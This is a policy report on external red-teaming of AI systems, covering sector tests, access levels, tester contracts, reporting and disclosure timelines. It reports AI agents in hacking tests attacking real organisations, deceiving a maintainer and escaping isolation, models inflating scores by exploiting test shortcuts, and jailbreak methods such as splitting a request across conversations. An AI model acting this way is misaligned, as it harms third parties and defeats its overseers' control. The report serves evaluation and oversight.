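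The team ran every prompt on three versions of ChatGPT and later on a fourth, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the event. Of the 1,504 answers, 20.1% were inappropriate. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o. About half of the inappropriate answers contained factual errors and a third showed bias.

These models are now old, and the participants were trying to cause failures, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a hospital's tool would fail today. The kinds of failure are more useful for planning a test.

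Many errors took a long time to check. When GPT-4 was asked for references to support its advice on pain, it cited three real papers, but none supported the advice. Someone who only checked that the papers existed would have missed the problem.

Other failures appeared only when the testers compared answers. They changed the patient's race but nothing else in the prompt. For white patients, the advice on counselling stressed empathy, while for Black patients it focused on keeping records in case of legal trouble. Either answer might look acceptable alone, so a medical team should write some of its prompts in pairs that differ only in a detail such as race.

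Updates can also make a model fail on prompts it used to handle acceptably. For 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer and a newer version gave an inappropriate one. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because models' answers vary and each version answered each prompt only once. A hospital should therefore keep its prompts and run each one several times after every update.

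More recent work covers more models and more of medicine. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three clinicians with experience in AI safety wrote the scenarios, which covered diagnosis, conversations with patients and administrative work. The researchers altered the prompts to provoke failures and scored the answers on seven dimensions.

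The scenarios span more than 150 subdomains, far more than three clinicians can know from their own practice. The test also ran the models at their default settings, outside any hospital. A hospital could use the test to reject a weak model before buying, but would still need to test how its own staff use the tool. Developers have since released newer models.

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found red-teaming in seven of the studies it included. One approach it describes used a team of clinicians, computer scientists and bioethicists. That mix makes sense for a hospital too, but its team should also include the people who will use the tool every day. A ward nurse, for example, may know that nobody reads past the first paragraph of a summary, which would make a correct warning on the second page useless.

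### Finance

The most developed legal model of external red-teaming applies to financial firms in the EU, although lawmakers designed it for cybersecurity. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required certain firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm and try to break into its live systems.

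The rules cover the largest banks. Jones Day (2025) also lists large payment companies, significant trading venues and insurers, and some crypto firms. For the banks that it supervises directly, the European Central Bank explains the procedure in the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). A test goes roughly like this:

1. The bank decides which critical functions to test, such as payments, and the ECB has to validate that scope.
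2. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and how.
3. The red team turns this research into a plan and attacks the live systems. The bank's defenders don't know that a test is under way.
4. The bank agrees on the reports and a repair plan, then sends the authority a summary of the findings along with the plan.
5. The authority issues an attestation if the test met the legal requirements.

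The ECB appoints a test manager who is independent of the team running the test inside the bank. If the bank breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem, the ECB can end the test, order a new one or refuse the attestation.

The European Union's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27* sets conditions for the testers. They must be highly suitable and reputable, and have expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-teaming. They must either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethics. They must also provide independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test properly, including the risk to the firm's confidential information.

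Article 26, the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires firms to test at least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval. Significant banks may use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff but must bring in outsiders for every third test. According to a recital on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman, internal testers need the supervisor's approval and must have no conflicts of interest, and the intelligence firm must always be external.

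A firm that tests every three years and uses its own staff whenever it can would therefore have an external red team test it once every nine years. That would be far too seldom for an AI product. A bank's chatbot that gets a new model twice a year would go through 18 models in that time.

DORA also leaves the bank to hire its own testers, who have the same reason as Ruth to keep a client happy. The test manager, who doesn't depend on the bank, reduces this problem by following the test closely. An organiser could copy that role cheaply by having one experienced pool member, with no ties to the deployer or developer, observe each test without taking part.

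DORA's division of responsibility between a firm and its suppliers would also suit AI. When a bank decides what to test, it must consider critical functions even if it has outsourced the technology behind them. If the test includes a supplier's systems, the bank must ensure that the supplier takes part and remains fully responsible itself for complying with the law.

If testing a supplier for one bank could disrupt its service to customers outside the financial sector or expose their data, several banks can share a test. The supplier signs the contract with the external tester, but one of the banks directs the work, and the test counts for all of them. The forty hospitals that use the same summarising tool could do something similar to save money. It is important that a hospital directs the test, because otherwise the supplier would choose and instruct its own testers.

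DORA does not include any test of whether an AI system gives good answers. A penetration test could include breaking into a bank by planting instructions in a document that its chatbot reads. But it would not cover a chatbot that wrongly tells a customer she can skip two mortgage payments without penalty, because that error involves no attack. A bank needs a separate test for such errors, with mortgage advisers and complaint handlers on the team.

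Some of DORA's methods also need changing for other sectors. A hospital can't let testers put false summaries in real patients' records. It could instead add invented patients to a copy of its system, plant known errors in their summaries and ask doctors to review a normal day's workload. The share of errors the doctors catch would show whether the hospital's number of dangerous summaries a month is closer to 20 or 100.

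### Elections

Voting rules in the United States differ between states and often between counties, and they change between elections. If a chatbot gives last year's registration deadline, someone can lose their vote, and this cannot be corrected afterwards.

In autumn 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had the firm Dewey Digital test seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The non-profit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports on more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common suggested searches.

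In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

How testers reach a chatbot can affect its results. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in June. They reached five of them through developer interfaces, which programmers use instead of the ordinary app, and acknowledge that these may lack safeguards found in the consumer products. Claude scored well below ChatGPT, with 64% of its English answers accurate and complete against 89%. That agrees with the autumn test, but missing safeguards could have affected the June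 scores. Future testers can avoid this doubt by using the same app as voters.

De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials to make sure their questions were ones voters really ask. The researchers prepared full answers from official sources before scoring the models. They counted an answer as incomplete if its main point was correct but a voter who followed it could still be turned away or have a ballot rejected. Spotting such omissions requires knowledge of how elections run.

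The models handled hostile questions much better than ordinary ones. When the researchers asked leading questions based on false claims, such as claims about voting machines, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time. But 29% of the English answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. A red team that only tried to make the models spread conspiracy theories would have missed this more common problem. Each hostile question was also a single message, so a persistent user might have got further.

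Both studies found worse performance in Spanish. In the June test, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. In the autumn test, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

AI products can also change between a test and an election. The advocacy group States United reports in *AI and Elections* that Google began replacing some written summaries with lists of links during the group's study. A test in June may therefore be a poor guide to the product that voters use in November. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous checks. An organiser could run a full test three months before an election and then repeat a short list of questions every week, with extra rounds after any court ruling that changes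 the rules.

Outside testing can lead to fixes. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the group's work before the 2024 German state elections substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. But limited access to data greatly restricted what the group could learn about other chatbots.

### Writing a mandate for a sector

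A sector mandate needs everything that a general scope contains, plus four parts that follow from these cases.

| Part | Hospital summaries | Mortgage chatbot | Voting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Ward doctors, nurses and a pharmacist | Mortgage advisers and complaints staff | Local election officials |
| Realistic tasks | Long, messy records, reviewed at normal speed | A customer who has lost a job and asks about missing payments | Questions in voters' own words, asked in the public app |
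| Local law and language | Privacy law, local drug names, patients' main languages | Lending rules where the customer lives | State and county rules, in English and Spanish |
| Route to an authority | The health regulator | The financial supervisor | The state election office |

Practitioners who help with testing should still be working in their field, because its rules and habits change. They also need a say in what counts as a serious error. An engineer may see a missing sentence about identity documents as minor, while an election official knows that people will go home without voting because of it.

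The tasks should include the documents and interruptions of a normal working day. Chang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a note about an invented patient that listed a caesarean section among past operations, and ChatGPT stated that the patient had never been pregnant. A tidy exam question would probably not have exposed that mistake.

Local law can make a polite, accurate answer harmful. At the same event, ChatGPT drafted a sympathetic letter telling a man that he had brain cancer. The user planned to leave it in the lobby of the man's workplace, which would have revealed his illness to his colleagues.

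The mandate should state which authority receives which findings, and how quickly. DORA is the clearest example, since the financial authority receives both the findings and the repair plan. A hospital could agree to tell its regulator within two working days about any error that might kill a patient. Election officials can publicly correct false information but don't supervise chatbots, so a mandate for election tests should also name a contact at each developer who can get an answer changed. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research that found a need for better coordination between election administrators, AI companies and civil society.

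### Conflicts of interest within a sector

Practitioners recruited as testers may have conflicts of interest that a form asking about ties to AI developers doesn't catch. Suppose a hospital helped design a summarising tool and receives 2% of its sales, or $800,000 a year if the supplier sells $40 million of it annually. The hospital's doctors may own no shares and truthfully declare no payments from any AI company, but a harsh report would still cost their employer money. The form should also ask about employers' interests, and the testers who rate that tool should come from other hospitals.

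Partnerships between hospitals and technology companies are common enough to matter. Chang and colleagues name Mayo Clinic, Stanford and NYU among the health systems that have worked with companies such as Microsoft and Google. Many of the study's authors work at Stanford. They published unflattering results, so there is no reason to think the partnership influenced them, but knowing about it helps readers judge for themselves.

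Practitioners can also be biased against a product. A medical coder whose job the product might replace has a reason to rate its mistakes harshly. Excluding everyone in that position would remove many of the people who understand the work, so it is better to have a second practitioner, whose job isn't at risk, rate the same answers separately.

Election testing attracts people with a stake in who wins. Innovating for the Public Good included questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates but none based on attacks against Republicans, so that part of its work can't show whether chatbots treat the parties alike. Tim Chambers, co-founder of Dewey Digital, said that the data on which sources chatbots cite would help prepare "AI strategies". That data can reveal a chatbot's weak sources, but it could also help a campaign influence the chatbot's answers. A tester's political interests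 don't invalidate a finding that a chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline, because anyone can check the answer against the official date. For questions about candidates, where there may be no official answer, an organiser should recruit raters from both parties and hide from them which chatbot wrote each answer.

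## Agreeing on access, confidentiality, publication and the developer's reply

A team's mandate has little force until the developer signs an agreement to honour it. The two sides should settle the terms before testing starts, because once a tester has found a way past the safeguards, the developer will know which wording would prevent that finding from being published. A pool that serves several developers can offer them the same standard agreement, which saves negotiating time and makes it obvious when one company wants a clause removed.

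### Access to the model

The EU Code provides for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and AEF-1 calls for "sufficient" access, but neither specifies what access a given test requires. To make these terms more precise, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level includes everything in the one before.

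| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning, with safeguards on or off | The model's standing instructions and tools, its safeguards and how well they perform, and brief statements about internal tests | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on their own data, see how likely each word of an answer was, and see how the filters respond | How the developer ran its own tests, and the model's settings | Roughly how capable the model could be in skilled hands, and whether its safeguards withstand targeted attacks |
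| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and change the model's internal workings, and test the filters separately | Full internal test reports, filter thresholds and a breakdown of the training data | Whether the model has hidden abilities, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

Rare failures show the difference between the first two levels most clearly. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A team at AL1 that asks 1,000 times has a 9.5% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A team at AL2 can read the probability of that answer directly. This works best for short, fixed answers, because a model can word long laboratory instructions in many different ways.

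A model that has learned to refuse questions about viruses may still know the answers, and some further training can bring them out. Testers therefore need AL2 to properly challenge a developer's claim that its model lacks the knowledge, but AL1 may be enough if the developer claims only that ordinary users can't get past the safeguards.

As of January 2026, no outside team had tried AL3 on a closed commercial model, according to Charnock and colleagues. The evaluators now moving into Anthropic and OpenAI may change that. Deeper access is risky for a developer because testers could leak its methods or work out details of the model's design. Temporary accounts, on-site work and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers reduce those risks. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2. They based the levels on what companies had made public, and the AI Office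 may read the Code differently than they do.

Testers usually need versions both with and without safeguards. If a tester attacks only the protected version and it refuses, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. Testing only the unprotected version doesn't show what customers can get. OpenAI says that groups testing GPT-5 for hacking and biological risks had both versions. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also widened a programme that gives vetted security professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards.

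Short testing periods limit what testers can do with their access. The Code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside teams had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The security company Irregular describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with less than three weeks usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model. The agreement can reserve the last few days for the version that will go on sale, and add a day to the test for each day the developer is late in opening the accounts.

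The agreement should include a separate clause on the developer's internal results. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but METR had no way to check this yes-or-no statement. Testers should at least see how the developer ran the tests behind such a statement.

### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. They are the best public evidence of what testers sign.

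One excerpt lets testers use their work for research, teaching and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's prior written approval. The excerpt doesn't set a deadline for OpenAI's decision, limit its reasons for refusing or let testers appeal.

The agreement's very broad definition of confidential information covers what testers learn about OpenAI's business and technology, the work they produce, and the terms of the agreement itself. If Ruth signed it, her log of forty messages, her report and the confidentiality clause itself would all be confidential. She couldn't complete the pool's declaration form, which asks about contract terms that limit what she may publish, unless OpenAI had already made those terms public.

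Unreleased models get extra protection because their outputs are confidential. A version counts as unreleased if the public doesn't have it by the planned publication date. After launch, this restriction no longer applies to tests of the released version. It still applies to tests of early versions and versions without safeguards that are never released, even though these can be the most informative tests.

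Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It also allows non-commercial research that uses only the public version of a model, even without OpenAI's approval. Its wording differs from the other excerpts and seems to come from a different contract, so some testers may not have these rights. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a tester who waits two years to publish will be describing a model four generations old. The developer could also argue that a weakness in a filter is a trade secret because it reveals how the filter works.

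OpenAI has good reasons for some of these restrictions. It could hardly give testers unreleased models and internal results if they were free to publish them. Publishing a working attack could also help criminals before the company has fixed the weakness. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports it has cleared, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1.

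Those reports prove that OpenAI allows outsiders to publish, but they can't show how often it refuses, because a refused report stays confidential. Even without refusing, a company can leave a request unanswered until the launch is over and few people care, or the testers may soften a draft in advance to get it approved.

The excerpts let a tester disclose information when a law or court requires it, if the tester tries to limit the disclosure. They contain no exception for a tester who wants to warn a regulator voluntarily, although the full contracts may have one.

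A fairer clause would let the developer remove only working attack instructions, personal data, and technical details on a list that both sides agreed before the test. The developer would have ten working days to request removals, and silence would count as consent to publish. If the two sides disagreed, a neutral third party would decide within a week. The developer could never remove the fact that a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was, how much effort it took to cause, or whether it had been fixed. Testers could warn a regulator at any time.

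### Keeping the test itself safe

In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that their models had attacked real organisations during outside tests of hacking ability. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times, with the internet deliberately available and the developers' hacking filters off. In ten runs, AI agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

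Some of the causes were mundane. Because of a mistake in the task, it sometimes looked impossible to solve without going out of bounds. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but didn't cover what the agents could do on the open internet (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic's models should not have had internet access during tests at Irregular. Anthropic told them in their instructions that they had none, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according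 to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to one underlying problem, which the company says it has fixed.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* distinguishes leaving the scope of a test from escaping a sealed environment. No model had to break out at AISI or Irregular, because the models already had internet access. AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so stronger isolation would not have helped. It needed clear limits on what agents could do outside the test environment and a way to enforce them. Strong isolation still matters for other tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a separate test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI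 models.

An agreement for this kind of test should include a sheet, signed by both sides, that lists the open connections and the reason for each. Before every run, the testers should try those connections and some that should be closed. They should also check again that no fictional name matches a real one, since people register new websites every day. A test of a chatbot with no tools or internet access needs much less than this.

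Checking a few logs afterwards is a poor substitute. If someone at Anthropic had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the sample would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Irregular adds that ordinary alarms don't help much in a hacking test, where almost everything the model does looks suspicious. Blocking every connection that isn't on an approved list is simpler.

The agreement also needs stop conditions. The test should halt automatically if the model contacts an unapproved address, uses a real person's password or sends a message to a stranger. Any tester should also be able to halt the test without asking the developer. Nobody should rely on the model to stop itself. In the incidents that Anthropic reviewed, only the newest of three models stopped after concluding that its target was real, and by then it had already broken in.

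AISI and Anthropic were slow to report the incidents. AISI stopped its test on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. Anthropic had identified its incidents by Friday 24 July and told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. Agreements could reasonably require each side to phone the other, and anyone affected, within 24 hours, including at weekends. Irregular also recommends deciding in advance how to share transcripts and other evidence. OpenAI said in August that it would review its own rules on most of these points, including internet access, passwords, stop conditions and notification.

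None of the organisations explains in its account who would pay for any damage. The fairest rule is that whoever controls the network pays if it leaks, and the developer pays if it gave the testers wrong information about the model. After a misunderstanding like Anthropic and Irregular's, the signed sheet would show who had made the mistake. Ruth's two-person consultancy couldn't afford a large claim, so the developer should also promise to cover testers who acted in good faith, and one of the two sides should carry insurance. These clauses only divide the cost between the people who sign them, so the owner of a hacked website could still sue either side.

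### Testing without an invitation

Many people look for flaws in AI products without an agreement with the developer. They risk losing their accounts or being sued, because companies' terms of use often forbid what testing involves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical one). It also suggested letting outside bodies such as universities vet researchers, so that a company couldn't protect only the people it liked.

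The EU Code now contains a safe harbour for those who sign it. In the United States, the Department of Justice told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but that doesn't stop companies from suing. Any safe harbour also depends on someone deciding whether the researcher kept to its conditions, which was one of the points Anthropic and Cathedral disputed in October 2026.

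Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. There they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test took place under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software.

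Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained limited access, and said that customers' conversations and its models were safe. It told The Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's software before turning to a supplier's, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

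The Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article, Stamos thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His opinion doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules. Both companies also have a stake in how serious the finding is, because Cathedral sells security tools and gains from a dramatic finding, and Anthropic gains from a minor one.

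Clearer rules would have left less to argue about. A developer should say whether its suppliers' software is in scope, and get the suppliers' consent if it is, because it can't give permission to attack systems that belong to someone else. The rules should require researchers to stop as soon as they can prove they have access, for example after opening a single record, and to copy nothing more. If researchers also had to send their activity logs to a neutral third party as they worked, that party could check whether they had disclosed everything.

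### What the report must contain

A finished report has to give readers enough information to judge how far they can rely on the result. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose that every evaluation report describe who the evaluators were, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. They found that most existing reports left out important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access.

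STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is more technical. It covers what a test measures, how the evaluators ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions, initially for chemical and biological risks. Charnock and colleagues cite its template as a way to describe tests thoroughly without publishing dangerous details.

To keep results from being misread, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring what a model can do, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models, since each purpose needs a different setup. They should also report how many tokens the model could use. When AISI raised the limit in a hacking exercise from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance rose by up to 59% and was still climbing. A team that stopped at 10 million would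 have measured only a lower bound on performance and should report it as one.

Under the playbook, evaluators should also check whether a score measures what it appears to measure. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

This is sound advice, but it comes from a company under test. OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own programming tool. The playbook's list of what to report leaves out the evaluators' ties and any changes that the developer requested, so an organiser needs *Audit Cards* as well. A short report that drew on all three might look like this:

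| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Testers and ties | Two virologists and a security engineer, none with income from the developer |
| Claim tested | A patient novice can't get useful help with growing a dangerous virus |
| System | The chatbot in the phone app, build of 3 March, with all safeguards on |
| Access and time | AL1, for 15 of the 20 working days requested |
| Effort | 310 conversations over 240 hours, all written by hand |
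| Result | Four conversations got past the safeguards |
| Checks | Two other virologists rated the logs separately; 12 conversations that crashed don't count |
| Refused or narrowed | The developer refused the version without safeguards, so the testers can't say what the model knows |
| Developer's changes | Two factual corrections, and one attack prompt removed |

The row on refusals needs to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer could easily get a cleaner report by refusing access. The testers should list what they asked for, what they got, the developer's reason for any refusal, and what they couldn't conclude as a result. They should do the same if the developer narrows the scope partway through.

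Publishing the testers' instructions also helps outsiders judge a result. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that AISI released some of the prompts from its July test, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. The security expert Bruce Schneier could therefore read what the agents had been asked to do, and he agreed that they had gone beyond it.

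### Corrections and deadlines

The testers should send the same unedited report on the same day to the organiser, the developer's head of safety, the board committee that oversees safety, if there is one, and any authority named in the mandate. If only the developer sees the first draft, nobody else can tell what the developer changed.

The developer then has five working days to point out factual errors, with evidence. If the report lists 40 messages for an attack but the log contains 38, the testers correct the number. If the developer thinks a "serious" finding is only "moderate", that is a difference of judgement, so the rating stays and the developer's objection appears next to it. The testers make every change themselves. The organiser keeps both versions and publishes a list of the differences, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report.

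The developer also needs to answer every finding by a fixed date. It can promise a fix, explain why it won't make one, or dispute the finding with evidence. After the outside review of gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

Without a deadline, a developer can leave a private report unanswered. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The firm said that the five flaws it had identified publicly each had a fix, but many of those it had reported privately were still waiting for one.

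Anthropic sets deadlines when it finds flaws in other people's software, and a pool could hold developers to similar ones. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will normally wait 30 days before publishing serious flaws and 45 days before publishing others, instead of 90. This applies to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. If nobody replies within 15 days, it will aim to involve an outside coordinator. Once a fix is available, it will wait another 30 days before sharing full technical details. It shortened the periods because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

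Anthropic also admitted that some serious flaws had passed its old 90-day limit without being published, so someone needs to enforce the deadline, and in a pool that should be the organiser. A weakness in a model can take longer to fix than a bug in ordinary code, because the developer may have to retrain the model. The 30 days should therefore apply to a written answer and temporary protection, with a separate date for the permanent fix.

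### One finding, from discovery to retest

Suppose the pool sends Ruth to test a chatbot from a developer she has no ties to. Nine days before launch, she gets past the chatbot's virus safeguards in about forty messages.

| Days to launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 | Ruth saves the log on the pool's encrypted system and phones the organiser, who alerts the developer the same day |
| 8 | Two virologists rate the log separately, and both find the advice accurate and useful to a novice. The organiser sends the unedited finding to everyone on the agreed list |
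| 7 | The developer repeats the attack 20 times and succeeds six times |
| 5 | The developer accepts the finding in writing and promises a filter that reads whole conversations instead of single messages |
| 3 | The filter is ready, and the retest begins |
| 1 | The organiser reports the result, and the developer decides whether to launch |

In the retest, Ruth first repeats her original attack 20 times, and it fails every time. If it still worked 30% of the time, as before, and each attempt were independent, the chance of 20 straight failures would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. So the filter has almost certainly helped. But 20 failures can't rule out a much lower success rate. An attack that worked 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, Ruth would need about 300 straight failures, so she has a program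 repeat the attack overnight.

Repeating an old attack shows only whether the developer has blocked that attack, so Ruth spends the rest of her time on variations, while a second tester who hasn't seen her log starts from scratch. On the second day, that tester gets the same advice by splitting the request across two conversations, which the new filter can't detect.

There isn't time to build another filter, so the developer launches on schedule but makes the chatbot refuse all questions about growing viruses. This will annoy biology students, and the developer promises a better solution within 30 days. The public summary appears on launch day. It lists two ways testers got past the safeguards, one that the developer has closed and one that it has blocked for now by refusing the whole subject. Both testers return when the new filter is ready, because the developer will then lift the block.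 If the developer had launched without the block, the summary would have listed the second weakness as open.

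## Judging what companies do now

Ruth's invented test ended with a public summary that listed both weaknesses. Readers of a real test usually have to piece such facts together from the developer's system card and whatever the testers publish. Ten questions cover most of what they need to know:

1. Does the developer name the testers?
2. Who chose the testers and their methods?
3. Does anyone disclose payments and other ties?
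4. How long did the testers have, and with which version?
5. What could they see and change?
6. Which risks did they test?
7. Did outsiders test effects on society or on particular sectors?
8. Did the testers publish their own account, and could the developer alter it?
9. Did the developer answer the findings?
10. Have the testers or their methods changed since the last model?

A missing answer can mean that the information wasn't disclosed or that the work wasn't done. If the documents don't mention payment, the reader should write "not disclosed", because the testers may have worked for free. The reader should write "not done" only when a tester or developer states that the work didn't happen. For example, METR (2026) wrote that its September test of Claude Opus 5.5 did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

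Scoring developers by adding a point for each good answer can hide the worst problem. A developer that rewrote the testers' conclusions could lose only one point for it and still score nine out of ten.

The questions are also about the testing and the documents rather than the model, so a dangerous model can do well on them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, makes the same distinction. It compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are without evaluating the models.

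### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Anthropic released its newest flagship model on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI released its own on 17 November with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

The testers themselves wrote some of the most useful accounts of the outside tests. METR (2026) examined how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers that model's biological abilities and safeguards, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers hacking.

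More of the answers are in documents on slightly older models, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, METR's (2026) account of its work on Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

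| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Names | Anthropic's card names METR | OpenAI's September card names AISI and Apollo Research |
| 2. Choice | Anthropic engages the testers | SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI but decided on its own methods |
| 3. Ties | METR worked under an unpaid agreement | SecureBio's full report reviews the work against AEF-1 |
| 4. Time | METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days | SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November |
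| 5. Access | METR could send prompts and read the model's reasoning | SecureBio had versions with all, some and none of the biological safeguards |
| 6. Risks | METR tested abilities relevant to AI research. Not done: alignment | SecureBio tested biology, and AISI tested hacking |
| 7. Society and sectors | Anthropic ran its own tests on self-harm, child safety and elections | OpenAI ran its own tests on health and teenage users |
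| 8. Publication | METR published text that Anthropic could edit. Not disclosed: most of the key evidence behind METR's deeper assessment | SecureBio and AISI published about two weeks after release |
| 9. Answers | Anthropic reported an incident that a partner had observed, and rated it "low severity" | SecureBio reports that OpenAI supplied a corrected version |
| 10. Renewal | METR had also tested Mythos 5.1 | SecureBio had also tested GPT-6 Astra |

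The table compares only these two companies, so it can't be used to rank them against Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. It also combines several tests of different models, and a good answer about one test doesn't apply to the others.

### Time with the version on sale

METR had ten business days with each of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, half the 20 working days that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra over 15 working days, but it received the updated versions that were candidates for launch only on 6 November, after nine of those days had passed.

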